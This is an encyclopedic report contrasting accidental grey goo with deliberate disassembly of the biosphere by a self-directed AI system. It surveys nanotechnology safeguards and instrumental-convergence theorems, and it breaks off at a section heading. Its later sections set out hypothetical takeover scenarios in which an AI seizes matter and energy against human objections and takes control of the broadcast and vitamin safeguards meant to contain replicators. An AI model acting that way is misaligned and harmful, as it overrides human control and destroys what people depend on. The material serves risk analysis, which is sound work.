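# Deliberate Disassembly of the Biosphere by Self-Directed Replicators, and How It Differs from Accidental Grey Goo

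## What grey goo is, and what deliberate disassembly is

Grey goo is a hypothetical disaster in which self-copying machines accidentally escape human control and turn living things into more copies of themselves. *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, made the idea famous. Deliberate disassembly of the biosphere (all the life on Earth's surface) is a different hypothetical disaster involving much the same machinery. In this case, a capable machine system uses self-copying machines under its control to take apart living things, or perhaps power stations and roads, because it has a use for the material, energy or space.

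Accidental grey goo and deliberate disassembly require different things to go wrong beforehand, and they would respond very differently to attempts to stop them. They might still look alike for a while to someone at the scene.

### Copying and doubling

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself. The glossary of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, adds the condition that it needs a supply of raw materials and energy. A free-living replicator can copy itself in the open environment, without supplied parts, fuel or instructions. A soil bacterium is free-living because it finds its own materials and energy. The T4 virus, one of Drexler's examples of natural molecular machinery, is not free-living because it needs a bacterium to make its copies. It punches a hole in the bacterium and injects its DNA, which directs the cell's machines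 to build more viruses. A machine that could copy itself only in a vat of special chemicals would not be free-living either.

Replicators are alarming because their number can double with each generation. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 seconds, about seventeen minutes, to copy itself. That is close to the pace of the fastest bacteria, which *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) puts at 900 to 1,200 seconds per generation. There are two machines after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000 and eight after 3,000. In general, if T is the replication time, one machine becomes 2^(t/T) machines after a time t. Ten doublings take less than three hours and give 1,024 machines, and twenty take about five and a half hours and give just over a million.

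A million such machines would weigh only a few billionths of a kilogram, since Freitas puts the mass of a replicator one thousandth of a millimetre across at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. The total passes one kilogram only at the forty-ninth doubling, nearly fourteen hours in. It passes a tonne after ten more doublings, which take no longer than the first ten did. This growth is exponential, meaning that every round multiplies the total by the same factor. The total stays hard to notice for most of that time and then quickly becomes enormous. Growth at this rate cannot last long, because it requires every machine to have enough raw material, enough power and somewhere to release its waste heat.

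### From roaming assemblers to a box on a desk

The machines in Drexler's book came out of a proposal about manufacturing. He points out that coal and diamond differ in how their atoms are arranged, as do diseased and healthy tissue. Industry from flint axes to silicon chips has handled atoms in bulk, in what he calls "unruly herds". Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing instead, in which tiny machinery would build products by placing molecules in exact positions. His evidence that something like this can work was the ribosome, a machine of protein and RNA that follows coded instructions to build proteins in every living cell.

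The central device in the early proposals was the assembler, a general-purpose machine that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules. The classic designs used parts made of diamondoid, a stiff, carbon-rich material resembling diamond. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build another assembler, which would make it a replicator. Part of the appeal was that a manufacturer could start with one assembler and let the number grow by repeated doubling. The early proposals therefore described something like an artificial microbe, very small and working in great numbers.

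Later descriptions of molecular manufacturing center on the nanofactory, a proposed desktop-scale machine, fixed in place, that turns feedstock (prepared raw material) into finished products according to instructions. Drexler's *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) describes it as having a fan and small rubber feet, and being about as mobile as a printer. He writes that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and that he regretted not having described the factory sooner. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's risks, as saying that the tiny fabricators inside would become inert if someone removed them from the factory or unplugged it.

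A nanofactory might well produce the parts of a second nanofactory. That would make it a replicator in the broad sense, but not a free-living one, because something outside would still have to deliver the feedstock and the instructions. Picturing molecular manufacturing as nanofactories rather than free-living replicators therefore does a lot to separate it from grey goo, but less to separate it from deliberate disassembly. A desktop nanofactory could not consume a forest itself, but if the proposal works as its advocates describe, a sufficiently general one could make parts for machines that can, provided that somebody or something supplies the design. Freitas and Merkle concede that manufacturing systems which can be made safe "could also be made dangerous".

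### What Drexler described in 1986

Grey goo comes from chapter 11 of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction". Its best-known passage, which Freitas and Merkle both reprint, describes two kinds of machine. The first is an artificial "plant" whose leaves are no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, but which still out-competes real plants for sunlight and starves the food chain by crowding the biosphere with inedible foliage. The second is a tough, omnivorous artificial "bacterium" that spreads like blowing pollen and consumes living matter directly, reducing the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler worried that such machines would be hard to stop, partly because they would be small and spread quickly, and remarked that people have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies.

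The term "grey goo" is meant as a point about value, whatever the replicators' colour or texture. Replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, and winning an evolutionary contest would not make them worth having. The warning that readers remembered comes next: "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

The general fear was much older than Drexler's version. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle cite writers from every decade since the 1910s who imagined self-replicating machines getting out of control or even displacing biological life. Drexler added a proposed molecular mechanism and a timescale of days.

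The accident in his warning is losing control of a machine already designed to live on wood, grass, insects and skin, in all weathers, while carrying its own building instructions. Nothing in the passage suggests that the machine gained these abilities through a mishap.

Popular retellings often changed what the accident was. In the version on daviddarling.info's *gray goo* page, somebody releases small machines to clean up an oil spill, their program becomes corrupted, and they begin to attack all carbon-based molecules, including those in living things. Here the fault makes the machines consume living matter, as well as giving them the chance to do so. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) has flying swarms of tiny robots that evolve, according to the University of Toronto Magazine. The magazine's summary of Drexler also departs slightly from the original story by merging the artificial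 plant and the artificial bacterium into one machine with the advantages of both. The replicators in the summary run on sunlight, blow about on the wind and chew up every living thing.

The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a version closer to the original, called the "Star Trek scenario" after a television episode about runaway "nanites". Someone puts considerable engineering effort into a bacterium-sized omnivorous replicator and gives it a few safeguards, such as a clock that shuts it off after a time. The clock fails, or one machine makes a copy with a defective clock. This failure only removes a limit on a machine that is already omnivorous, whereas a corrupted oil-spill program would have to give its machine the ability to digest something new. Drexler, who by 2004 had come to regard grey goo as an obsolete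 distraction, wrote that it would have drawn less attention under the name "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". That name also describes the 1986 machines more accurately.

### Ecophagy, a word for any cause

Freitas proposed a more neutral term, ecophagy, for the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators. Global ecophagy is the same process across the whole planet. The term describes what happens to the living world without specifying who or what caused it.

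Living matter is the obvious target because it supplies both carbon and energy. By Freitas's figures, life is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and the Earth's crust about 0.03 per cent, so a machine with carbon-rich parts would find far more of the carbon it needs in a forest than in the rock beneath. Living matter can also be burned to power its own disassembly, while ordinary rock holds very little usable energy.

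Freitas treats "global ecophagy" as simply the better name for the grey goo problem, but his own paper applies it more widely. One of his scenarios has machines multiply on the sea floor, using carbon from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, before they move on to life on land. Another, which he calls malicious ecophagy, is an outright attack. Given that range, it is clearer to keep "grey goo" for the accident and use "ecophagy" whatever the cause. Deliberate disassembly overlaps with ecophagy without coinciding with it: it leaves out the accidents, and it takes in factories, buildings and other industrial systems that are not alive. (The Foresight Institute's glossary also has an entry for a "disassembler", which is something else again, an instrument that takes a structure apart a few atoms at a time in order to record how it was put together.)

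### Who or what decides

Most of the older literature on nanotechnology divides the danger into accidental and deliberate harm. The Foresight Institute's chapter separates peaceful uses, where harm is accidental or unintended, from aggressive uses, where people intend it. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* asks whether a plague of replicators could come about "by accident or malevolent design", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise lists accidental and deliberate misuse as separate risks. This division is sensible, but it assumes that anyone who decides to start the process is human.

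A machine system acting on its own goals fits on neither side, because the process is planned but nobody need intend the harm. It makes more sense to sort the cases by who or what decides to disassemble living matter. In grey goo nothing makes that decision, in an attack people do, and in deliberate disassembly, as meant here, the machine system does. "Self-directed" means that the system's own goals and plans steer the process, rather than a human order or a fixed copying routine. The system "decides" in the sense that it compares possible courses of action by their expected results and carries out the one that best serves its goal, which implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

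| | Grey goo | Human attack | Self-directed disassembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A fault or a careless release | People who want to do harm or to threaten it | A machine system's own plan |
| What it aims at | Nothing beyond more copies | Death, damage or leverage | Material, energy or room for some further goal |
| Whether it adapts to resistance | Only within its built-in routine, or through chance copying errors | Yes, as fast as the attackers can change their machines or tactics | Yes, as far as the system can detect resistance and plan around it |
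| When it stops | When food or energy runs out, or defenders destroy it | When the attackers have what they want, give up or lose | When more disassembly no longer serves the goal, or defenders prevent it |

Freitas's outline of malicious ecophagy shows that a planned process can differ greatly from grey goo even when the machines are very similar. The attackers scatter seed machines near the target, and these multiply as stealthily as possible on local material. When they reach some critical number, they all stop copying and start destroying. Grey goo would keep copying for as long as it could, but these machines stop because there are enough of them for the plan.

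A self-directed system could follow the same first two steps but end with a different one. An attacker wants to cause damage or the fear of it, whereas a system that needs carbon, or land for power plants, would destroy whatever lived there as a side effect. It would therefore have reasons to be selective that neither grey goo nor an attacker would have. It might take the forests of one region and leave the sea alone, or use free-living replicators for a week and then switch to ordinary factories. It could eventually have enough material if its goal required a fixed quantity, but not if its goal was to get as much as possible.

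The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If attackers lose control of their replicators, the result is grey goo, whatever they first intended. If a person orders an AI system to mount an attack and it obeys, the attack is still that person's. The harder case is a system that is given a broad and innocent instruction, such as to increase some kind of output, and chooses disassembly as a step its operators never considered. This is self-directed disassembly, because the step came from the system's planning. People made a mistake in the goal they gave the system and the means they left within its reach, but the copying machinery may have worked exactly as designed.

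This report is about the last kind of process, which a machine system directs, and it has never happened. Nobody has built a nanofactory, or a machine that both feeds itself in the wild and copies itself. A 2004 Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, gave Drexler's view that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators but that nobody could build them with the tools then available. The evidence therefore consists of physical estimates, laboratory work on some of the components, and arguments about how a capable system would behave.

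## Why an accident is unlikely to produce a machine that eats the biosphere

Grey goo could arise by accident in two ways. A machine built for some ordinary purpose could gain the ability to feed and copy itself in the wild, through a fault or a long run of copying errors, as the corrupted oil-spill cleaners do in the popular story. Or someone could build a free-living replicator on purpose and then lose control of it, which is closer to what Drexler warned about in 1986. The usual engineering argument is very strong against the first kind of accident, much weaker against the second, and very weak against deliberate disassembly.

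### Five abilities in one small package

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny machine. A nanofactory would have only one of them. Freitas (2006) quotes the list in *Molecular Manufacturing*, in an essay against banning the technology.

| Ability | What a free-living replicator needs | What a nanofactory has |
|---|---|---|
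| Mobility | A way to travel through the environment | None: it stays where its owner puts it |
| Shell | A thin barrier against ultraviolet light and all sorts of chemicals | The case of a desktop machine, with no such barrier around each tiny fabricator |
| Control | A complete blueprint of itself and a computer to interpret it, both small enough to carry | Instructions from outside |
| Metabolism | The means to break random chemicals down into simple feedstock | None: somebody delivers the feedstock |
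| Fabrication | The means to turn feedstock into working parts | Yes |

A nanofactory is for making things, so the other machinery needed to eat the biosphere would serve no purpose in it. According to *Nanofactory*, a page on the MolecularAssembler.com site, the main input would be a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, and the owner would also have to provide electricity and cooling.

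Metabolism is probably the hardest of the missing abilities to add. A leaf is a mixture of cellulose, lignin, proteins, water and minerals, and the mixture varies between plants. A free-living machine would have to break this material down into the few kinds of molecule its fabricators accept, extract energy from it, and keep the residue from jamming its mechanisms. Control is also difficult. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) points out that a more complex device needs a larger computer to store and process its own blueprint.

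The combination is possible, since simple bacteria have all five abilities, as Anissimov (2004) notes in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*. But bacteria acquired them over an immense number of generations, and every ancestor was already alive and copying itself. A nanofactory would have to acquire four of them more or less together, in working order and in miniature, without having even part of any of the four to start with. Faults mostly remove functions from machines. Chris Phoenix, the Center's research director, concluded in The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* that "If gray goo happens, it will be deliberate."

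### Tools that can make more tools

The ability to copy itself does not distinguish grey goo from a factory. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) described a factory made of many small fabricators and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. "Safe exponential manufacturing" (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) explains why this need not be alarming. Its abstract appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

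They distinguish machinery that copies itself from machinery that is "autoproductive", meaning that it can make another set of the same machinery if it has outside help. Blacksmith's tools are autoproductive. A smith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to forge another hammer and pair of tongs, which a second smith can use to forge more. The tools can't multiply on their own, because the smith has to supply the iron, the fire and the knowledge of what a hammer looks like.

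A nanofactory would depend on its owner in the same way. It needs pure feedstock because its fabricators handle only the molecules their designers planned for. It also has no built-in description of itself. The plan for making another nanofactory is one of many files the owner might send, and it can stay on somebody else's computer.

Productive capacity can still double with each round, which is what "exponential" refers to in the paper's title. But the speed of growth then depends on the supply chain, and whoever controls the supply chain can stop the growth.

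Phoenix and Drexler also argue that the factory is a better way to make things than a swarm of free-floating assemblers. A single microscopic fabricator cannot build a large product, so many machines have to share the work in either design. In the factory they favour, the smallest machines make tiny blocks and larger ones join the blocks into progressively bigger parts, which is easiest when all the machines are fixed in one place. In a swarm, each machine would also need its own shell, propulsion, computer and chemical plant. The swarm would have to build all of that equipment again for every new machine, and none of it would end up in the product.

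Developing a nanofactory also does not seem to require building anything dangerous along the way. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, the early machines would be tools that could not operate on their own. Drexler concluded that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need.

This argument is convincing for a manufacturer on Earth with piped gas and mains electricity, but less so where supplies are expensive. Freitas and Merkle point out that the replicating lunar factories engineers proposed to NASA in 1980 would have carried complete plans of themselves, although the same study considered having workers on Earth direct the factory remotely. Anissimov suggests that replicators for mining asteroids could get loose by accident, since they would run on sunlight, take their carbon from the rock, and face no gravity or air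 friction. An asteroid miner would not threaten life on Earth, but it shows that an engineer could have a peaceful reason to build several of the five abilities into one machine.

### Safeguards for small machines that copy themselves

Some proposals for Earth still included small replicators. Freitas and Merkle's 2004 book, for example, has a design for a molecular assembler that copies itself, and they rely on other means to stop it from surviving in the wild.

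The most important of these is the broadcast architecture, in which a single central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to a great many tiny constructors, for example as pulses of pressure. Each constructor carries out the instructions as they arrive and never stores the plan of what it is making, so one that loses the signal can do nothing. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends messenger RNA to as many as ten million ribosomes that hold no plans of their own. They call the arrangement "inherently safe", and say this is particularly clear when the central computer is large and "under our direct control".

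The vitamin architecture applies the same idea to materials. The designer makes the machine depend on a fuel or component that does not exist in nature, so that an escaped machine starves. Freitas and Merkle also see an advantage in their assembler taking carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, because it would then not compete with living things. That protection is weaker, because some simple hydrocarbons occur in nature, and Freitas's own sea-floor scenario has replicators that live partly on methane.

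Guidelines that the Foresight Institute and others drew up in 1999 and 2000 include both of these safeguards and several more. As Freitas and Merkle list them, designers should program termination dates into their devices and route control signals throughout each device so that no part can work independently. Any machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that a single copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. These rules are voluntary. The Foresight Institute asked developers to adopt "self-imposed controls" modeled on the rules biotechnologists had accepted for recombinant DNA.

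### Could copying errors add up?

Replicators would certainly make errors. Freitas and Merkle report that, in Drexler's 1992 designs, a minimal assembler could tolerate one error in a hundred million operations, and more mature systems might make one in 10¹⁵. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If placing each atom takes roughly one operation, even the mature systems would make about fifty billion errors per kilogram of new machines. Because errors would be so common, the case against dangerous drift has to rest on their effects.

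Drexler argues that designed machines are brittle. In a summary in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009), he says that anything capable of evolving must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and remain competitive after each one. Living things can do this because they descend from a long line of ancestors that did. An engineer's machine is full of parts that have to match, so a random change to one usually breaks the machine. Freitas and Merkle quote his conclusion that building a replicator able to evolve "would be a distinct and challenging goal".

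A comment on the Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* page identifies a gap in the argument that machines are too brittle to evolve. Evolution works on a machine's instructions, which need not be brittle even if the machine is. Suppose a machine grows from a highly compressed code in which one bit sets the width of its pipes. Flipping that bit changes every pipe, fitting, valve and support from quarter-inch to half-inch at once, and the new machine works. The objection is sound, but engineers can avoid this style of design. Freitas and Merkle recommend a literal blueprint over a compact recipe for growth, partly because a blueprint leaves less scope for evolution. Encrypting the instructions goes further, because a flipped bit then has no orderly effect.

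Some errors could spread without any change to the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix's example of a badly made robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same defect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that causes other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives reasons to doubt that such faults would lead anywhere. He starts from Price's equation, a general formula for natural selection:

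change in the average of a trait = covariance (relative fitness, trait)

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If the machines are nearly identical and copy themselves at nearly identical speeds, it is close to zero and selection has almost nothing to act on. In one thought experiment, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky prion cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The faster line gains one extra doubling after about a hundred million generations, or about 3,000 years. But with the replicator mass that Freitas assumed, the descendants of a single machine would equal the mass of the Earth after only about 131 doublings. The population would run out of material long before selection could build anything complicated.

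This is a good argument against the slow evolution of a new ability, such as a metabolism, but it does not cover the loss of a safeguard, which may take only one step. A reader's reply beneath Yudkowsky's post describes a case much like the defective clock in the "Star Trek scenario", in which a mutation leaves one nanobot's descendants without the circuit that shuts off copying, so they keep copying after all the others have stopped. The covariance is then as large as possible, because only the mutant line is still reproducing. With billions of errors in every kilogram, an engineer could not assume that this one would never occur.

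Better design can remove much of this danger. An off switch is a separate part, so a machine may work without it. A checksum, which tests whether the instructions are intact, has a similar weakness if the machine can skip the test and still build. Encryption is safer because a machine with a broken decoder cannot read its own plans. A machine that copied itself by inspecting its own body would pass on physical faults directly. For such machines, Freitas and Merkle similarly recommend spreading the controls through the whole machine, so that a daughter without them does not function.

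A constructor that loses its off switch can become grey goo only if somebody had already designed it to survive and replicate in the natural environment. If it needs a broadcast signal or an artificial vitamin, it makes some unwanted copies until the signal stops or the vitamin runs out.

### What the argument takes for granted

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology stated in 2003 that there was "no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. The wording is "absolutely no risk" in the later passage that Freitas reprints without objection. Freitas is more careful in his own writing. He thinks that designers can reduce the chance of a malfunction to an "arbitrarily low probability" by adding enough safeguards, and he concedes that "accidents do happen".

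Freitas became slightly more cautious over time. In the 2004 version of the same discussion, he and Merkle wrote that the emergency response to such accidents "will be equally effective" as the response to fires. In 2006 Freitas changed "will" to "may". He also added that the biosphere needs time to adapt to new replicators, as invasive species show, and that people may have to step in to prevent severe damage.

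The Center's claim of "absolutely no risk" is defensible only in a narrow sense. Its reason is that developing and using molecular manufacturing "will create nothing like gray goo". If manufacturers build only fixed factories that run on purified chemicals, the accidental transformation of a factory into a free-living replicator does seem about as unlikely as any engineering failure could be. Nobody can calculate the probability, because nobody has built such a factory. The claim does not cover what else people might build, and the Center worries about irresponsible hobbyists, whom it compares to the amateurs who release computer viruses they barely understand. A hobbyist who released a replicator, expecting it to die out before it spread beyond one field, could cause grey goo by accident.

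The larger limitation is that most of the premises concern motive, cost and good practice. Phoenix and Drexler say that advanced nanotechnology could produce runaway replicators "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they take the possibility seriously enough to want governments to prohibit anything resembling one. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving agrees that such machines would need deliberate design, and is highly uncertain whether anyone could make them. That uncertainty is about chemistry, and the argument from factories does not resolve it.

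Even if the designer wants a free-living replicator, building one is still difficult, because something has to move the machines, protect them, digest what they find and direct the building. The replicators could still be made resistant to mutation, and a system with a plan would probably choose this, since copies that drifted would stop serving the plan. But the designer now has an incentive to build them, and voluntary rules no longer offer any protection. A legal ban would help only if somebody could enforce it against the designer.

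The broadcast and vitamin architectures are the weakest safeguards if the designer is a self-directed machine system. In both, the small machines cannot work without a central supplier, which is a safeguard only while people run the supply. If the system runs the central computer and the vitamin plant, the same features give it constructors it can control that are smaller and simpler than independent ones. Freitas and Merkle list the ability to redirect constructors quickly to a new product as an advantage of broadcasting, and the system would have this advantage too. It would still have to get the signal and the vitamin to machines scattered over open country, which is harder than supplying them in a tank.

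A deliberately designed system might not need all five abilities in one small package. Grey goo would, because a lone escaped microbe-sized replicator has to do everything for itself, but a designer can divide the work among different machines. Anissimov imagines an impatient nation that uses extremely large collecting machines to take forests apart for feedstock, then purifies the material for its nanofactories. Each nanofactory could be immobile and limited to specific feedstock, as Phoenix and Drexler require.

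Drexler contrasts evolution with design because a designer can change many parts at once in a coordinated way, and can pass through intermediate versions that would never work as physical machines. A nanofactory is too brittle to drift by small steps into something that eats wood, since almost every step on the way is a broken machine. But an engineer, or a machine system that does engineering, can work through the broken versions on paper or in simulation and build only the final one.

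## Why a capable system might choose to take the biosphere apart

An engineer who wants to sell products has little reason to build a machine that can live on leaves and wood. An AI system with a large goal of its own might have a reason, because large projects use a lot of matter and energy, and living things contain both. The usual argument assumes that the system plans well and cares little about what it uses up, but not that it is malicious or has any particular goal. The argument doesn't settle whether living things are the best material available, which depends more on facts about carbon and sunlight than on AI.

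### From almost any goal to a demand for matter

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). He proposed that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things, such as improving themselves and gathering resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players.

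The robot compares plans by how many wins it expects from each. More computing power would help it search for moves, and more money would pay for books and tutors, so plans that obtain either score higher. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so those plans also score well if they are likely to work. It might trade for resources that others hold, but it might also steal them or kill for them. It would prefer to get resources sooner, to use them for longer and to keep others from using them first. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that the system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

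Bostrom gave the idea of convergent instrumental goals its standard form in 2012. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes a definition on which an instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Acquiring matter and energy is an obvious candidate. Bostrom also defended the "orthogonality thesis", roughly that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a system considerate.

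A system with a modest final goal can still use a lot of resources. Bostrom's example is a system that has to make 32 paperclips and has already made them. It cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the system continues as long as checking has no downside and no other action scores higher. Real checking does have downsides, so the example is better as a warning about small goals than as a forecast.

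In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the same reasoning to molecular manufacturing. He wrote, in the best-known sentence in this literature, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing what an AI would do once it had molecular nanotechnology, could rearrange matter across the solar system, and could take things apart with little effort.

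Read literally, it does not explain well why people would be in danger. Eight billion people weighing 50 kg each, at 23 per cent carbon, contain about 9 × 10¹⁰ kg of carbon, or about 0.02 per cent of the carbon in living things. A system that needed carbon would find much more of it elsewhere. Omohundro remarks that most resources are ultimately in space. A general demand for matter therefore does not single out the biosphere, let alone people. Whether the system would take apart a particular forest depends on how it treats places it doesn't care about and on what the forest contains.

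### A model of an agent that is indifferent to a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, took up the question of places the system doesn't care about. Their universe consists of n separate regions. Each region is in some state, and at every time step the agent picks an action for each one. Some actions are available only if the agent assigns particular resources to the region, and an action may use resources up, return them or yield new ones. The agent's score, or utility, is a sum over the regions:

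U = U₁(final state of region 1) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The agent carries out whichever feasible series of actions gives the highest total. It is "indifferent" to a region if the region contributes the same amount to the total whatever state it ends in. If the agent is indifferent to a region that holds a forest, paving over the forest does not change the total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and also produces something new. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A replicator released in a forest would be another example, if it worked, because the system would end up with both the original machine and its copies.

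They prove three theorems about this agent:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region, since doing so costs nothing.
- Suppose also that the extracted resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could have done without them. Then every best plan extracts resources from the region.
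- Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can change the total by at most Δ. If the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, every best plan still extracts resources.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

A simplified version of the Bit Universe, the paper's own example, illustrates the theorems. It has two regions, a Factory and a Forest, with four cells each. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, where X means that the cell's energy is spent. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent starts with no energy, the Factory starts as 0000, and the Forest starts as 1010. The agent gets one point for every 1 in the Factory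 at the end and no points for anything in the Forest.

If the agent stays out of the Forest, it has to burn part of the Factory to improve the rest. Burning two cells gives it enough energy to change two others, for a final score of 2. If it burns the whole Forest, it has enough energy to change every Factory cell and scores 4. No other plan does as well, so the agent always leaves the Forest as XXXX.

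Now suppose that the agent also gets w points for every 1 in the Forest. Its best plan depends on w:

| Points for each 1 in the Forest | Forest at the end | Factory at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1X1X | Three 1s and an X | 3 + 2w |
| More than 1 | 1111 | One 1 and three Xs | 1 + 4w |

The change at ½ agrees with the third theorem. The Forest can affect the total by at most 4w points, and burning it gains the agent 2 points in the Factory, so burning it all is worthwhile when 4w is less than 2. In the last row, the agent values the Forest more than the Factory but still changes the Forest, filling every cell with the 1s it prefers. Anyone who lived in the Forest and wanted it to stay 1010 would lose in all three cases.

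### How much the model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that a literal maximiser would have to be more or less omniscient, and that their model cannot be used to predict when a more limited system would begin to behave this way. They also place the agent outside the world it acts on, so nothing in a region can damage it unless a special rule allows it. They treat other agents only as parts of the environment whose reactions the agent can predict.

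In the model, one region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources. This matters a great deal for ecology, because a real forest affects the rainfall, rivers and soil around it, and a real factory may need the water. If burning the Forest also damaged the Factory directly, the agent would have a reason, missing from the equations, to keep some of the Forest.

"Extracts resources" is also a much weaker phrase than "takes apart". An agent that felled a few trees, or bought timber from the people who lived there, would satisfy all three theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their agent to trade as long as trade yields more than force. In the example, the agent strips the Forest bare because burning a cell uses no resources and the Forest cannot resist. Whether stripping a real forest is the best plan depends on the resources needed and the resistance met.

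The physicist Frank Tipler and others have suggested that a powerful system would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that pointing to more energy elsewhere is not enough, and that the objector has to show that stripping Earth as well would leave the system worse off.

This is correct, but it applies only when the system has idle resources. Machines working a rich deposit are not idle, so a system with few machines might take a long time to reach a poor one. Self-copying machinery weakens this protection, since the system would have to spare only a few seed machines, which would copy themselves using material from the poor deposit.

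### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind fall well short of what people use them to prove. Establishing that power or resources would help agents with many different goals is easier than establishing that the agents would therefore pursue them, and it is harder still to establish that they would do so far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law.

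Thorstad mainly criticizes a different theorem, from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states of its world. Under most shuffles, the agent does better by moving to where it can reach many states rather than few. Being shut down is a single state with no way out, so under most shuffles the agent does better to avoid it.

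Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same counting method then implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states was not a good guide to behaviour in the original argument either.

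Dreamland does not affect the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which do not count states, but Thorstad's general complaint does apply to them. Their step from "useful" to "pursued" relies on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region, or nearly so. Thorstad is right that someone has to show real systems would be like that. Thorstad doubts they would, partly because systems trained on human writing understand moral reasons. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. However, a chatbot's answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real machinery.

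Tarsney, replying to an earlier version of this criticism, agrees that the existing theorems rest on special assumptions, including the separate regions and resource rules in Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and sets out a more general version. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's final goals, so that any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favorite, and that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value for those goals. One option gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney proves, for several precise versions of this definition, that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the one with less.

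Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible options by power will predict what such an agent is likely to choose in every case. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection against the worst few, while one that dislikes most outcomes mainly wants better odds of its few favourites, so which of two positions is more powerful depends on the agent's preferences. This difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would make that attractive, and an agent whose alternative was to have very little influence might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Tarsney thinks the argument might predict relatively little in a world of many rivals with roughly equal power.

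A system that could take forests apart over everyone's objections would be close to the position where Tarsney finds the argument most predictive. The argument is therefore fairly good at predicting what a maximising system would do after it had escaped opposition, but much worse at predicting whether any system would get that far. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and is unsure how hard it will be to give them better ones.

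Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If everyone in a group of friends would go along with anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Raw material is different, because the same carbon cannot be in a tree and a machine at once, so the system would have to take the tree apart to use its carbon.

### What living matter is worth

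Freitas drew up an inventory of the carbon on Earth that a replicator might use.

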